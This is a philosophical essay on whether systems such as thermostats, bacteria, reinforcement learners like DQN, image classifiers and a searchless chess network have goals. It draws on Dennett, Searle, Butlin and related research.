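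Benefit cannot be the whole answer, because people pursue many things that do no one any good. A smoker looking for a lighter is as goal-directed as a woodpecker looking for grubs. Bedau claims only that value is part of what is missing. The thermostat also differs from the bowl in having a separate part that sets the target. If someone turns the dial to 16°, the same sensor, switch and heater will work to keep the room at 16°. The bowl has no such dial, but someone could build a bowl with adjustable screws, so this difference is not sharp enough for a definition.

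### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett changed the question from what a system is like inside to how we can best predict what it will do. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later works, he distinguished three ways to make such predictions. From the physical stance, we use the system's make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its situation, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs.

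Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. An opponent has no hope of calculating its next move from the flow of electrons, and few opponents have read its program. But a player who assumes that the computer wants to win and that it knows where the pieces are can often predict its move by looking for the best one. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail.

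John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, applied similar reasoning to much simpler machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he ascribed to a thermostat three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about unrelated matters, such as who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy conceded that people can understand a simple thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and he chose the example partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy.

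He gave several reasons why such talk can still be useful. We may be unable to observe a machine's internal state, or a full simulation may be far too slow. The same description also fits thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; a valve had stuck, so the system could not turn off the hot water.

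McCarthy also preferred to ascribe the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for what a machine does, so a stone gets none. This rule covers goals too, because he treated a goal as a belief that something would be good. It separates the thermostat from the diagnostic network quite well. The thermostat's belief that the room is too cold doesn't explain why it turns on the heater unless we add the goal of a comfortable room. We can explain the network's answer of 15.4% without a goal, by saying that it believes the patient has a 15.4% chance of being ill and reports what it believes. Adding a goal of being accurate wouldn't help us predict anything more, since the network does nothing to become more accurate.

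Critics object that too many things would have goals on this view. Dennett raised the problem himself in *True Believers* (1981), with the example of a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We can predict the lectern's behaviour perfectly from this belief and desire. Dennett answers that the stance must give us predictions we could not otherwise have made, and we already knew that the lectern would stay put.

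The thermostat also does badly by that standard, at least for anyone who knows how it works. Most of what we would expect of someone who wants a warm room, such as closing a window or putting on a jumper, is false of a thermostat. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case at one end of a scale. If engineers gave it more senses and more ways to heat the house, its internal states could plausibly be about fewer other things. He saw no point on the scale at which real beliefs and desires suddenly begin.

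Another objection is that if goals depend on what helps us predict, the same machine seems to have a goal for a puzzled homeowner and none for its engineer. Dennett replied that the patterns in behavior exist whether or not anyone needs them to make predictions. He imagined Martians who can predict every particle in a stockbroker's office. They would still miss something if they failed to see that a phone call, a letter and a nod could all be ways of ordering the same shares. This makes goals less dependent on the observer, but it leaves open how strong a pattern must be to count as a goal. Researchers have since used this idea to build a formal measure of how goal-directed a system is.

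### Intrinsic and derived aims

The philosopher John Searle took McCarthy's thermostat as a sign that the whole approach had gone wrong at the start. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that any study of the mind should begin from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared three remarks about thirst. When I say I am thirsty, I report a state I really have. When I say the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty, the meaning is real, but it derives from people who use French. When I say my lawn is thirsty, I am only speaking as if the grass had a desire.

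Searle thought that saying a thermostat wants warmth is like saying a lawn is thirsty. Without people to interpret it, the thermostat would only be a switch that opens and closes. He accepted that some machines have aims, since he regarded the brain as one. He thought an artificial system with the brain's causal powers could have a mind, but that running a program was not enough to give it one.

*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a question that Rosenblueth and Wiener asked in 1950. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it makes whether a person or a mechanism steers it. Searle could answer in the same way, that the two cars may behave identically but only the human driver wants the man dead.

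Dennett replies in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) by imagining someone who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century. He builds a robot to protect his capsule for the 400 years he will spend frozen inside it. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots, and it must work out many of its own plans because its builder can't foresee every situation. On Searle's view, all the robot's aims derive from the sleeper's. But Dennett points out that biologists describe human bodies similarly, as machines that natural selection built because they preserved and copied genes. If the robot's aims are merely derived because they came from the sleeper, then human aims are merely derived too, because they came from natural selection, which has no aims of its own.

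The argument works well against the view that a machine's goals aren't real because engineers put them there. It works less well against Searle, who can agree that evolution explains why people get thirsty and still say that thirst is a conscious state that a person is really in, whatever its history. Dennett denies that there is any further fact beyond what a system does and is disposed to do. So the two disagree more about consciousness than about where goals come from, and the robot example doesn't settle that disagreement.

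### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

Some philosophers and biologists accept that goals can exist without consciousness but deny that a thermostat has any. Their standard example of an unconscious thing with goals is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It swims roughly straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. As it swims, it compares the present sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago, because it is too small to find its way by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. If the concentration is rising, it waits longer before it tumbles again. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the bacterium gradually moves to where there is more sugar.

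As a feedback system, the bacterium is similar to a thermostat. It senses a quantity and responds to it, and its response affects what it senses next. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde note in *Defining Agency* (2009) that the bacterium has no access to its own movement through space, so it senses only a concentration that rises and falls where an observer sees a gradient.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought the important difference was what the feedback is for. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he objected to the cybernetic account on the grounds that a machine exists whether it is running or switched off, whereas an organism must constantly take in matter and energy to rebuild itself, and dies if it stops for long. In a later essay, which Barandiaran and colleagues quote, he wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." On this view, sugar is good for the bacterium whatever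 anyone else thinks, while a thermostat's setting matters only to the people in the house.

Barandiaran and colleagues turn this idea into three conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity according to a norm of its own. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is not acting when her hand shakes, because no norm governs the movement. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is the source of the activity. The bacterium meets all three conditions, since it makes its own membrane, drives its own swimming and finds the food it needs to survive.

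The thermostat seems to fail the first and third conditions, because people decide that its sensor, switch and wires count as one object and choose the temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues add that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies a norm imposed from outside, such as a function someone else chose for it to optimise. That standard would rule out the influence diagram and, if we apply it strictly, most systems that learn from reward.

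Their definition counts every living thing as an agent, but it may also count other kinds of self-sustaining organisation, such as a set of habits that keep each other going. So they do not hold that only living things can be agents, though others often associate them with that view. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that their conditions do not mention life, and considers whether groups of people, or people combined with machines, could be agents.

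### Whether a goal needs a stake in survival

The main reason for requiring a stake in survival is that it seems to determine a system's goal without relying on an observer's interpretation. Nothing in the physics of the marble makes the bottom of the bowl a success and the rim a failure. But some outcomes keep the bacterium alive and others kill it, so success and failure appear to be facts about the bacterium itself.

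But many goals have little to do with survival. People go on hunger strike, and honeybees die after stinging a mammal. Even *E. coli* does things that don't help it survive. Some strains make a toxin against rival bacteria, and a cell that releases it usually bursts and dies. The biologist Julius Adler reported in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. It swims in response to what its receptors detect, which usually helps it survive.

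A defender can say that a being needs a stake in survival to have any goals at all, but that once it has goals, they may be about other things. This fits the hunger striker, but it weakens the original argument, because we can no longer identify the goal from what survival requires. If the striker's goal is political reform, something other than her metabolism, such as her beliefs and plans, must make it her goal. We then need a reason why a system without a metabolism could not have beliefs and plans. Barandiaran and colleagues recognise part of the problem, and ask what to say about adaptive behaviour, such as a reflex, whose mechanism works independently of the rest of the organism. In the later paper *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for success and failure in how patterns of perception and movement fit together. They require that a system start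 an action in relation to a goal, adjust it along the way and end it appropriately, for example by recognising success or by giving up. A thermostat can adjust what it does along the way, but it has at most a trace of the other two abilities.

In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett traces how ideas of value and norms developed in enactivism, Di Paolo's school of thought, starting from the work of Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. He finds that enactivists define these ideas in a problematically ambiguous way. They must explain why being necessary for a thing's continued existence should make something good for it. Bedau points out that a whirlpool in a bath needs a steady flow of water to persist, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool in the way that it is good for a plant. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude the whirlpool because it does not adjust its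 behaviour to keep itself going. But their account then depends partly on feedback again, and the thermostat also has feedback.

Suppose a robot finds its own electricity, replaces its worn parts and avoids anything that might damage it. On Jonas's view, it would still lack a goal if it could sit switched off in a cupboard for a year and then start again. On the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues, it might qualify if its parts depended on one another so closely that each would decay without the rest. So an engineer could apparently give the robot goals by replacing its steel frame with one that crumbles whenever the power fails, without changing anything it does while running, which is hard to believe. The contrast with living things is also less sharp than Jonas suggests, since biologists routinely keep *E. coli* in freezers for years, with its metabolism stopped, and then revive it.

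The view works better as an explanation of why something matters to a system than as a test of whether the system pursues an outcome. The torpedo has no stake in its own survival, and succeeds by destroying itself. A captain trying to escape it should still assume that it will keep turning towards the ship.

### Goals and moral status

Some philosophers hold that a being's welfare consists in getting what it wants. If anything with welfare also deserves moral consideration, then which systems have goals is an ethical question. On this view, if the thermostat's goal counts as a desire, opening a window on a cold night would make things slightly worse for the thermostat, and we would have some reason, however weak, to keep the window shut for the thermostat's sake.

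Almost nobody accepts this. One way to avoid it is to say that only living things have goals of their own, but this leads to a similar difficulty, because a course of antibiotics kills billions of bacteria that were all swimming towards food. Another way, which someone sympathetic to Dennett might take, is to let the strength of a system's moral claim depend on how rich its goals are. The thermostat's claim would then be above zero but too small to matter.

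It seems better to deny that every goal is a desire of the kind that matters for welfare. Bedau makes a related distinction about plants. Water is in a plant's interests because the plant does better with it, but the plant presumably has no psychological attitudes and so takes no interest in the water. Theories that tie welfare to desire require a system to take an interest in something, and feedback alone doesn't show that it does. Many who hold such a theory would add that the desire must belong to a conscious being, as Searle thought all real desires do. On that version, even if we proved that an AI system pursued a goal, we still wouldn't know whether anything could go well or badly for it.

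## An image classifier and a game player

AlexNet (2012) and DQN (2015) are neural networks. AlexNet labels photographs, and DQN plays Atari video games about as well as people do. Once trained, they work in much the same way. AlexNet takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a number for each of 1,000 labels. DQN takes in the pixels of the game screen, returns a number for each joystick action, and performs the action with the largest number. Butlin argues in his 2022 paper that DQN has goals and AlexNet has none, because of how each learned.

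### Dretske's three conditions

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet, finds it tasty, and from then on pecks mainly at red pellets. For Dretske this is action, because it meets three conditions:

- Some internal state of the bird goes along with a feature of its surroundings. Here, its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view.
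- The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state goes along with red pellets. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would have brought no more food in that state than in any other.

Dretske thought this kind of learning turns the visual state into something like a belief that a red pellet is present. He required learning partly to exclude simpler cases. A thermostat has a state that goes along with cold and turns on the heater, but its makers set up that connection. Dretske's other example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that he could not see why learning should matter when evolution or a designer could produce the same connection. Butlin grants that learning matters so that he can make a different point.

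Butlin objects that AlexNet also meets Dretske's three conditions. After some training, a certain pattern of activity inside the network correlates with photographs of pandas. Because of this correlation, the network learns to give the label "panda" a high probability when the pattern occurs. Butlin says AlexNet pursues no goal, so Dretske's conditions must be too weak.

This only reports how the case strikes Butlin, so by itself it will not persuade anyone who suspects that AlexNet does have a goal. Dretske might have agreed with Butlin. He once wrote that real artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. The argument for treating AlexNet differently comes from comparing it with DQN.

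### How the game player learns

DQN learns by reinforcement, with points in the game as its reward. It estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action a in each situation s, counting later rewards for less. Researchers write this estimate as Q(s, a). Haas's guide for philosophers, *Reinforcement learning*, illustrates it with coffee. Grinding the beans is not rewarding, but it has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is rewarding.

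After each action the system calculates the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward that has just arrived, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The first two terms make up a new estimate of what the action was worth, made one step later with slightly more information. The system moves its old estimate, Q(s, a), part of the way towards the new one. Haas compares this to someone who on Monday gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday gives only 60%. Tuesday's forecast is a reason to think Monday's was too high, even before Saturday comes.

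Suppose a very short game consists of taking a key, which earns nothing, and then opening a chest, which earns 10 points and ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9, the system moves each estimate half of the way (a learning rate of 0.5), and all estimates start at zero. In the first game the errors are

take the key: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its value stays at 0

open the chest: 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its value rises to 5

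In the second game they are

take the key: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25

open the chest: 10 + 0 − 5 = 5, so its value rises to 7.5

If the system keeps playing, the two values approach 9 and 10. Taking the key has never earned a point, but credit for the chest has passed back to it.

In a variant of the game, the player can grab a coin instead of the key. Grabbing the coin earns 1 point and ends the game, so its value can never rise above 1. After two games with the key, the system already assigns a higher value to taking the key, even though the coin earns more points immediately. It takes the key because of what that leads to, which Butlin calls instrumental behaviour.

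DQN can't keep a separate number for every possible screen, so a neural network computes the estimates. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) describes how it is trained. DQN stores records of its play, each containing a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that came next. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce the squared temporal-difference error on randomly drawn records. This closely resembles supervised learning, except that the records contain no correct answers, so DQN has to construct a target using its own estimate of what the next situation is worth.

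AlexNet's outputs cannot be instrumental, because they have no effect on which photograph comes next. Even if they did, AlexNet could not learn to exploit the effect. If a website showed more pictures of whichever animal AlexNet had just named, answering "panda" might lead to a run of easy photographs. But training would still compare each answer only with the correct label for that photograph, so "panda" would get no credit for the easy photographs that followed.

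### Butlin's two conditions and some hard cases

Butlin calls his proposal the instrumental view. An entity is an agent if and only if:

1. it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, and does so because of a process that includes learning; and
2. that process is sensitive to instrumental value.

Under Butlin's second condition, the process must be "influenced by information about input-output-input contingencies", meaning which inputs follow which outputs. It must also have the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over episodes of interaction with the environment. Butlin intends his accounts of agency and of goals to be equivalent, so on his view something has goals if and only if it meets these conditions.

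Butlin requires a system to learn from how its earlier actions affect later ones. A robot programmed to take the shortest route through one particular maze makes moves that are useful for later moves, but it has learned nothing. AlexNet has learned, but not from such effects.

How a system chooses its actions does not matter to Butlin, who counts both R-Max and systems that use Monte Carlo control as agents. R-Max learns tables of what each action leads to and how much reward each situation gives, then searches several steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions. A system that uses Monte Carlo control plays many whole games, averages the total reward that followed each action, and then favours the actions with higher averages. It never represents which situation an action leads to.

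He does not count a planner that works out the best policy from a model its programmer supplied, because it hasn't learned anything and depends almost entirely on what the programmer knew. Oddly, this means that if R-Max learned exactly the tables that a programmer had typed into a planner, the two programs could run the same search and choose the same actions, but on his view only R-Max would have a goal.

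Butlin also thinks that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents. A bandit problem is like a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, where the system has to find out which machine pays best. Pulling a lever doesn't change the machines, so there is no better situation to reach. But a good bandit system will sometimes pull an unfamiliar lever that it expects to pay less, because what it learns may help it choose better later. So it also gives up reward now to get more over the episode. The pull changes the system's information rather than the machines, but it is unclear why that should make the pull less instrumental.

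Butlin thinks DQN remains an agent after its weights are frozen, which engineers often do once it plays well enough. In his view, an output is an action if the right kind of learning explains why the system produces it. This is still true of a frozen DQN, even though it can no longer learn from consequences. It also means that DQN becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

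### From functions to goals

These verdicts are based on the selected-effects theory of biological function, in which a part's function is whatever it did that caused natural selection to keep it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so only the pumping is its function.

But something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin mentions Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose, which persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Butlin therefore follows Nicholas Shea, who names particular processes that can create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. On this account, parts of AlexNet have functions. Training preserved the weights that detect pandas because they helped produce correct labels, much as natural selection preserved hearts.

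Goals require a more specific kind of feedback. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes the next situation as well as the reward. The system stores information about what tends to follow what, and the rules for updating that information make greater reward over a whole episode more likely. We can then explain an output by what it contributes to later. For example, the system took the key because doing so tends to lead to 10 points. Functions can belong to parts of a system, but Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because the whole system plays a game from start to finish.

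The weak point in Butlin's view is its emphasis on sequences. Dretske's bird pecks and immediately gets food. If the bird could learn only in this way, its pecking would apparently have no goal on Butlin's view, although getting food seems as good an example of a goal as any. Butlin could reply that real birds also learn longer sequences. That explains why real birds are agents, but it doesn't explain why the simpler bird wouldn't be one.

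Butlin leaves living things for later work, but says it would support his account if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not. The swimming bacterium would presumably not be an agent, because its response to sugar evolved and was not learned. He adds that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

His account also does not settle what a system's goal is, because the history of learning may show that a system has a goal without showing which one. He describes DQN's actions as contributing to greater reward, but Turner's argument implies that training in the short game would equally favour a system that pursued open chests.

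### A copy trained on the right answers

The hardest case for Butlin is a supervised copy. Suppose engineers record what a trained DQN does on every screen, then train a new network on pairs of screens and actions, just as they would train AlexNet on photographs and labels. If the training works perfectly, the copy will press the same buttons as DQN in every situation, so it too will leave the coin and take the key. Butlin says the copy is not an agent and so has no goal, because agency depends on a system's history and not only on what it is disposed to do now.

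He admits that, in a sense, the copy acts for the sake of later reward. It takes the key because DQN did, and DQN took the key because of the chest. But the copy's training included no information about which actions led to which results. The same training would have worked as well on records of a player who always took the key and then stood still.

Rusu and colleagues made copies of this kind. They trained a separate DQN on each game, froze it, recorded its play, and trained a new student network on the records. In one version, the students learned only which action their teacher rated highest, and nothing about the score. The researchers started the test games from positions that human experts had reached, to check that the students had not simply memorised sequences of button presses. The student achieved 78% of its teacher's score at Breakout, 95% at Pong, 101% at Freeway and 148% at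 Q\*bert. Another version, which also learned how highly the teacher rated the other actions, reached 95% at Breakout and 155% at Q\*bert.

So real copies don't behave exactly like their teachers, and sometimes they do better. They also cope with positions they did not reach themselves. If self-correction shows a goal, it would be hard to say that DQN has one but the student doesn't.

The consequences of a system's actions can also shape what it learns by copying in another way. Suppose a system begins a long task by choosing a left or a right door. The left door leads to success 80% of the time and the right door 20%, and at first the system picks each door half the time. Out of 100 attempts, about 40 succeed through the left door and 10 through the right. The engineers discard the failures and train the system, by ordinary supervised learning, to imitate its own 50 successes. It now picks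 the left door 80% of the time. After another round, it picks the left door about 94% of the time.

Each step of this training supplies a "correct" output and penalises the system by −log p, as AlexNet's training does. But the process as a whole favours the left door because of what that door leads to, so it seems to meet both of Butlin's conditions. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) draws a general connection between supervised and reinforcement learning through reward-weighted regression, which gives more weight to examples with better results. The boundary that matters to Butlin therefore does not quite match the one between these two kinds of learning.

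Current practice is often close to that boundary. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes two common ways to collect examples for supervised training. Developers can record a stronger model's successful attempts for a weaker one to imitate, or repeatedly train a model on data it has produced. For *Harness-Search* (2026), researchers built a training set of 1,132 responses from the recorded work of GPT-5.5 on 181 search queries. They removed actions whose tool calls had failed but did not check the responses against correct answers, so the filter did not select for searches that ended well. On Butlin's view, whether supervised training gives a model a goal could depend on such details of how the data is filtered.

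One could also accept that a system's history determines whether it has a goal and still think that the copy has one. We say that a newborn animal's heart has a function, even though natural selection acted on the animal's ancestors and not on the animal itself. By the same reasoning, the copy may inherit DQN's goal, because its behaviour derives from DQN's behaviour, which learning shaped by its consequences. Butlin replies that, for the copy, talk of instrumental value is merely a gloss on the function it was trained to approximate. But he would need to explain why the animal can inherit a function from its ancestors if the copy cannot inherit a goal from DQN.

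### Swampman

If a thing's history decides whether it has goals, then an accidental duplicate of a person should have none. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, destroying his body and by coincidence turning the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought it could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and had no thoughts at all.

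Most people find this hard to believe. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder reports informally asking colleagues what stopped them from adopting theories that base the content of thoughts on evolution and learning. Swampman was the main obstacle. Butlin accepts the consequence that a swampman would not immediately be an agent.

Ruth Millikan defends this sort of answer in *On Swampkinds* (1996). We can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs have copied their genes from common ancestors and selection has kept them alike. Swampman has no such connection to other people and resembles them only because he happens to resemble Davidson, so the science of human psychology does not cover him. His organs have no functions either. She remarks that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

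Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp*, agrees that we can't treat Swampman as a specimen of a thinking being and draw conclusions from him, but thinks the story has a different use. Scientists sometimes study what a part of the brain does by removing it and seeing whether the animal can still perform some task. Similarly, we can remove history from an explanation and see whether the explanation still works.

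Suppose a faulty computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained DQN exactly. We could trace the same calculations in this accidental network as in the real DQN and predict the same moves. But we could explain why its weights are so good for playing the game only as an astonishing coincidence. We therefore need learning to explain how DQN came to play well, but not to explain which button it presses next.

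Millikan's defence also gives Butlin little help with the supervised copy, because the copy is not an accident. Rusu and colleagues trained their students to resemble their teachers, so someone who studied the teacher would learn a lot about the student. By Millikan's standard for a scientific kind, the two plausibly belong together.

### Whether present causes are what matter

The main alternative is that whether a system has a goal depends on what happens inside it when it acts, such as reasoning about what to do, and not on how it came to be that way. Butlin objects that it is hard to distinguish DQN from AlexNet on this view, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. He thinks DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not, so he concludes that the difference must lie in their histories.

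DQN may not have much of a goal either. The system that learned to take the key had settled on values of 9 for taking the key and 10 for opening the chest. If someone empties the chest and then lets the system open it four times, starting each time with the key in hand, the value of opening the chest falls from 10 to about 0.6. If the system then starts again from the beginning, it will still take the key and ignore the coin, because the value of taking the key hasn't changed. With the same update rule, it makes this mistake in four games before it switches to the coin.

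A system that searched ahead with a learned model would take the coin in the first game, because its model would predict that the key now leads to an empty chest. Psychologists make a similar distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit, which Butlin says his account of goals is not meant to capture. But that distinction is closer to what many people mean by "goal".

In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin holds that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that also search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of a further kind of agency, which he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. He thus keeps his verdict on DQN but accepts that what a system does when choosing an action also matters.

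*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent solely by its present ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. On this definition, a planner whose programmer supplied its model could be an agent, and so could an accidental duplicate of one, which reverses two of Butlin's verdicts. DQN is a doubtful case because it estimates how much reward each action will bring but does not predict what will happen. Having learned from correct answers would not by itself rule out the supervised copy, which would have to be judged by what goes on inside it.

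This approach seems better for predicting what a system will do when circumstances change. A frozen DQN and a perfect copy of it will make the same mistakes with the empty chest. If engineers turn learning back on, DQN will adjust to the change, while a copy that keeps training on the old records will not. But this difference is in how the two systems learn from now on, and someone who thinks only the present matters can recognise it as easily as Butlin can.

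### Stricter standards

Others think DQN does too little to qualify. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that agency in an engineered system may require it to learn by interacting with the physical world. Bacteria and Venus flytraps meet the paper's standard for agency, but DQN has only interacted with video games. This standard seems strange, because a robot that learned to stack boxes in a warehouse would pass, while one that learned the same skill in an accurate simulation might not.

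Another requirement is that agents set some goals for themselves. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that a system can be driven by goals it has been given, but reserves "agent" for one that develops new goals along the way, like an animal that learns to crack open one kind of object and then tries to open others. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning models usually treat highly rewarding situations as goals and the situations that lead to them as subgoals. That suits a video game, where the score defines success, but what an animal finds rewarding depends on its goal at the time. Deriving goals from rewards may therefore get the order wrong for animals, though this doesn't show that it is wrong for DQN.

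Butlin distinguishes having goals from having desires. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on his later work, explains the distinction with Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on every radio he finds, although he sees nothing good about doing so. Radioman reliably brings about an outcome, but it is odd to say that he wants it. For a state to be a desire, Butlin also requires that it play a part in practical reasoning, and that the system acquire and revise its aims in ways that tend to make them coherent.

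Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, similarly asks for some unity of purpose before we call a system an agent. A network built by Rusu and colleagues is a good test case. They trained it to imitate ten DQNs, each an expert at a different game, and it averaged 89% of their scores. It uses a different set of outputs for each game, selected by a label. Even someone who believes that a network trained to imitate another inherits its goal might hesitate to say that this one is a single agent with ten goals.

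## A chess network that only rates moves

Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed, but not a classifier trained on plain log likelihood. One commenter in an online discussion of the paper objected that someone could train a classifier in the same neutral way to sort chess moves by quality, and that it would become a chess player as soon as people called its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". If only the label changes, the difference between a player and a classifier can't lie in the model.

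### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained such a classifier at Google DeepMind and describe it in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which other researchers often cite as "Grandmaster-level chess without search". Chess engines normally search, meaning they work through many possible sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. The researchers wanted to know how well a neural network could rate moves without doing this.

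The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and gave the positions to Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to score each legal move, and the researchers converted its scores into chances of winning. A one-pawn advantage becomes about a 59% chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion ratings, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to compute.

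The network takes in a position and one legal move, both written as text. It divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and estimates the probability that Stockfish's rating of the move falls in each one. The training penalty is −log p, slightly blurred to give some credit for neighbouring bins. In tests on a small network, plain −log p worked almost as well. The network received no reward for winning and played no games during training.

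To make the network play, a short program lists the legal moves, runs the network on each, and plays the move with the highest expected rating. With the largest network, which has 270 million weights, this program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Memorization can't explain its puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

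Others have since extended the idea. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that the blurred penalty lets such a network solve puzzles about as well as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that taught itself chess, even when AlphaZero searches. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) used 54.3 billion ratings and added a search program around the network. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a network with the newer Stockfish 17 and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, aimed for playing strength instead of copying another engine. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks beat theirs at a similar size with less computation.

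### The label, the code and the network

Suppose White has three legal moves, which the network rates at 71%, 50% and 8%. A website could print these numbers beside a finished game as commentary, and nobody would say the network was playing. The short program plays the 71% move. If an engineer changes "highest" to "lowest" in its code, the program plays the 8% move and is playing to lose. A program that chose the move rated nearest to 50% would try to keep the game level.

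The network does the same calculation every time, so the label doesn't make it a player. The code determines whether the ratings lead to a move and what result the play is aimed at. The question had a similar role when someone asked the hospital's network which treatment goes with recovery.

But the ratings suit a program that plays to win better than one that plays to lose. Each rating estimates how likely a move is to win if the player plays well afterwards, because that is what Stockfish estimates. The program that plays to lose would be slightly clumsy at it, because its ratings are estimates for a player that will play to win from the next turn on.

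Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to name Stockfish's preferred move directly. These networks output a move, so the surrounding code does almost nothing. In their tests on small networks, this version solved 65.7% of the puzzles, while a version that rated moves solved 83.3%, mostly because ratings provide far more data to learn from. If the form of the output determined whether a network had a goal of its own, the weaker player would have one and the stronger player would not, which is hard to believe.

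Even with its program, the rating network doesn't quite play to win. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves the mate will take, but the researchers recorded every such case as 100%, so the network can't distinguish a quick mate from a slow one. In one game against a human, a small version could have forced mate in three moves but chose a mate in five. The network has no record of its earlier moves, so on the next turn it might switch to another winning line. *Skepticism About DeepMind's “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* points out that with a king and rook against a lone king, the network can alternate between winning lines without ever giving checkmate.

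The researchers solved this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all had ratings above 99% and Stockfish agreed that they were winning. Without this help, the network and the short program choose moves that lead to highly rated positions, then play aimlessly once every good move has the same rating. If the combination pursues anything, it is a high rating, which in most positions leads towards checkmate.

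### Looking ahead inside a network

The network might still do something internally that resembles playing to win. The best evidence comes from Leela's policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position without searching. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Leela's network considers later moves. They note that it is similar in design and strength to the DeepMind network. The DeepMind network may therefore have learned to look ahead as well.

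In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice, even though neither the knight nor the pawn goes there.

The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve but a weaker version could not. For each puzzle, they changed a small detail of the position so that the right first move was no longer good. They ran the network on the changed position, copied its internal activity for a single square, and pasted that into a run on the original position. In the tenth layer, doing this for the square of the player's second move, h4 in the example, lowered the odds of the right first move enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it for the most sensitive of the other squares,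 excluding the square of the first move and the square they had altered, would on average have reduced that 50% only to about 37%.

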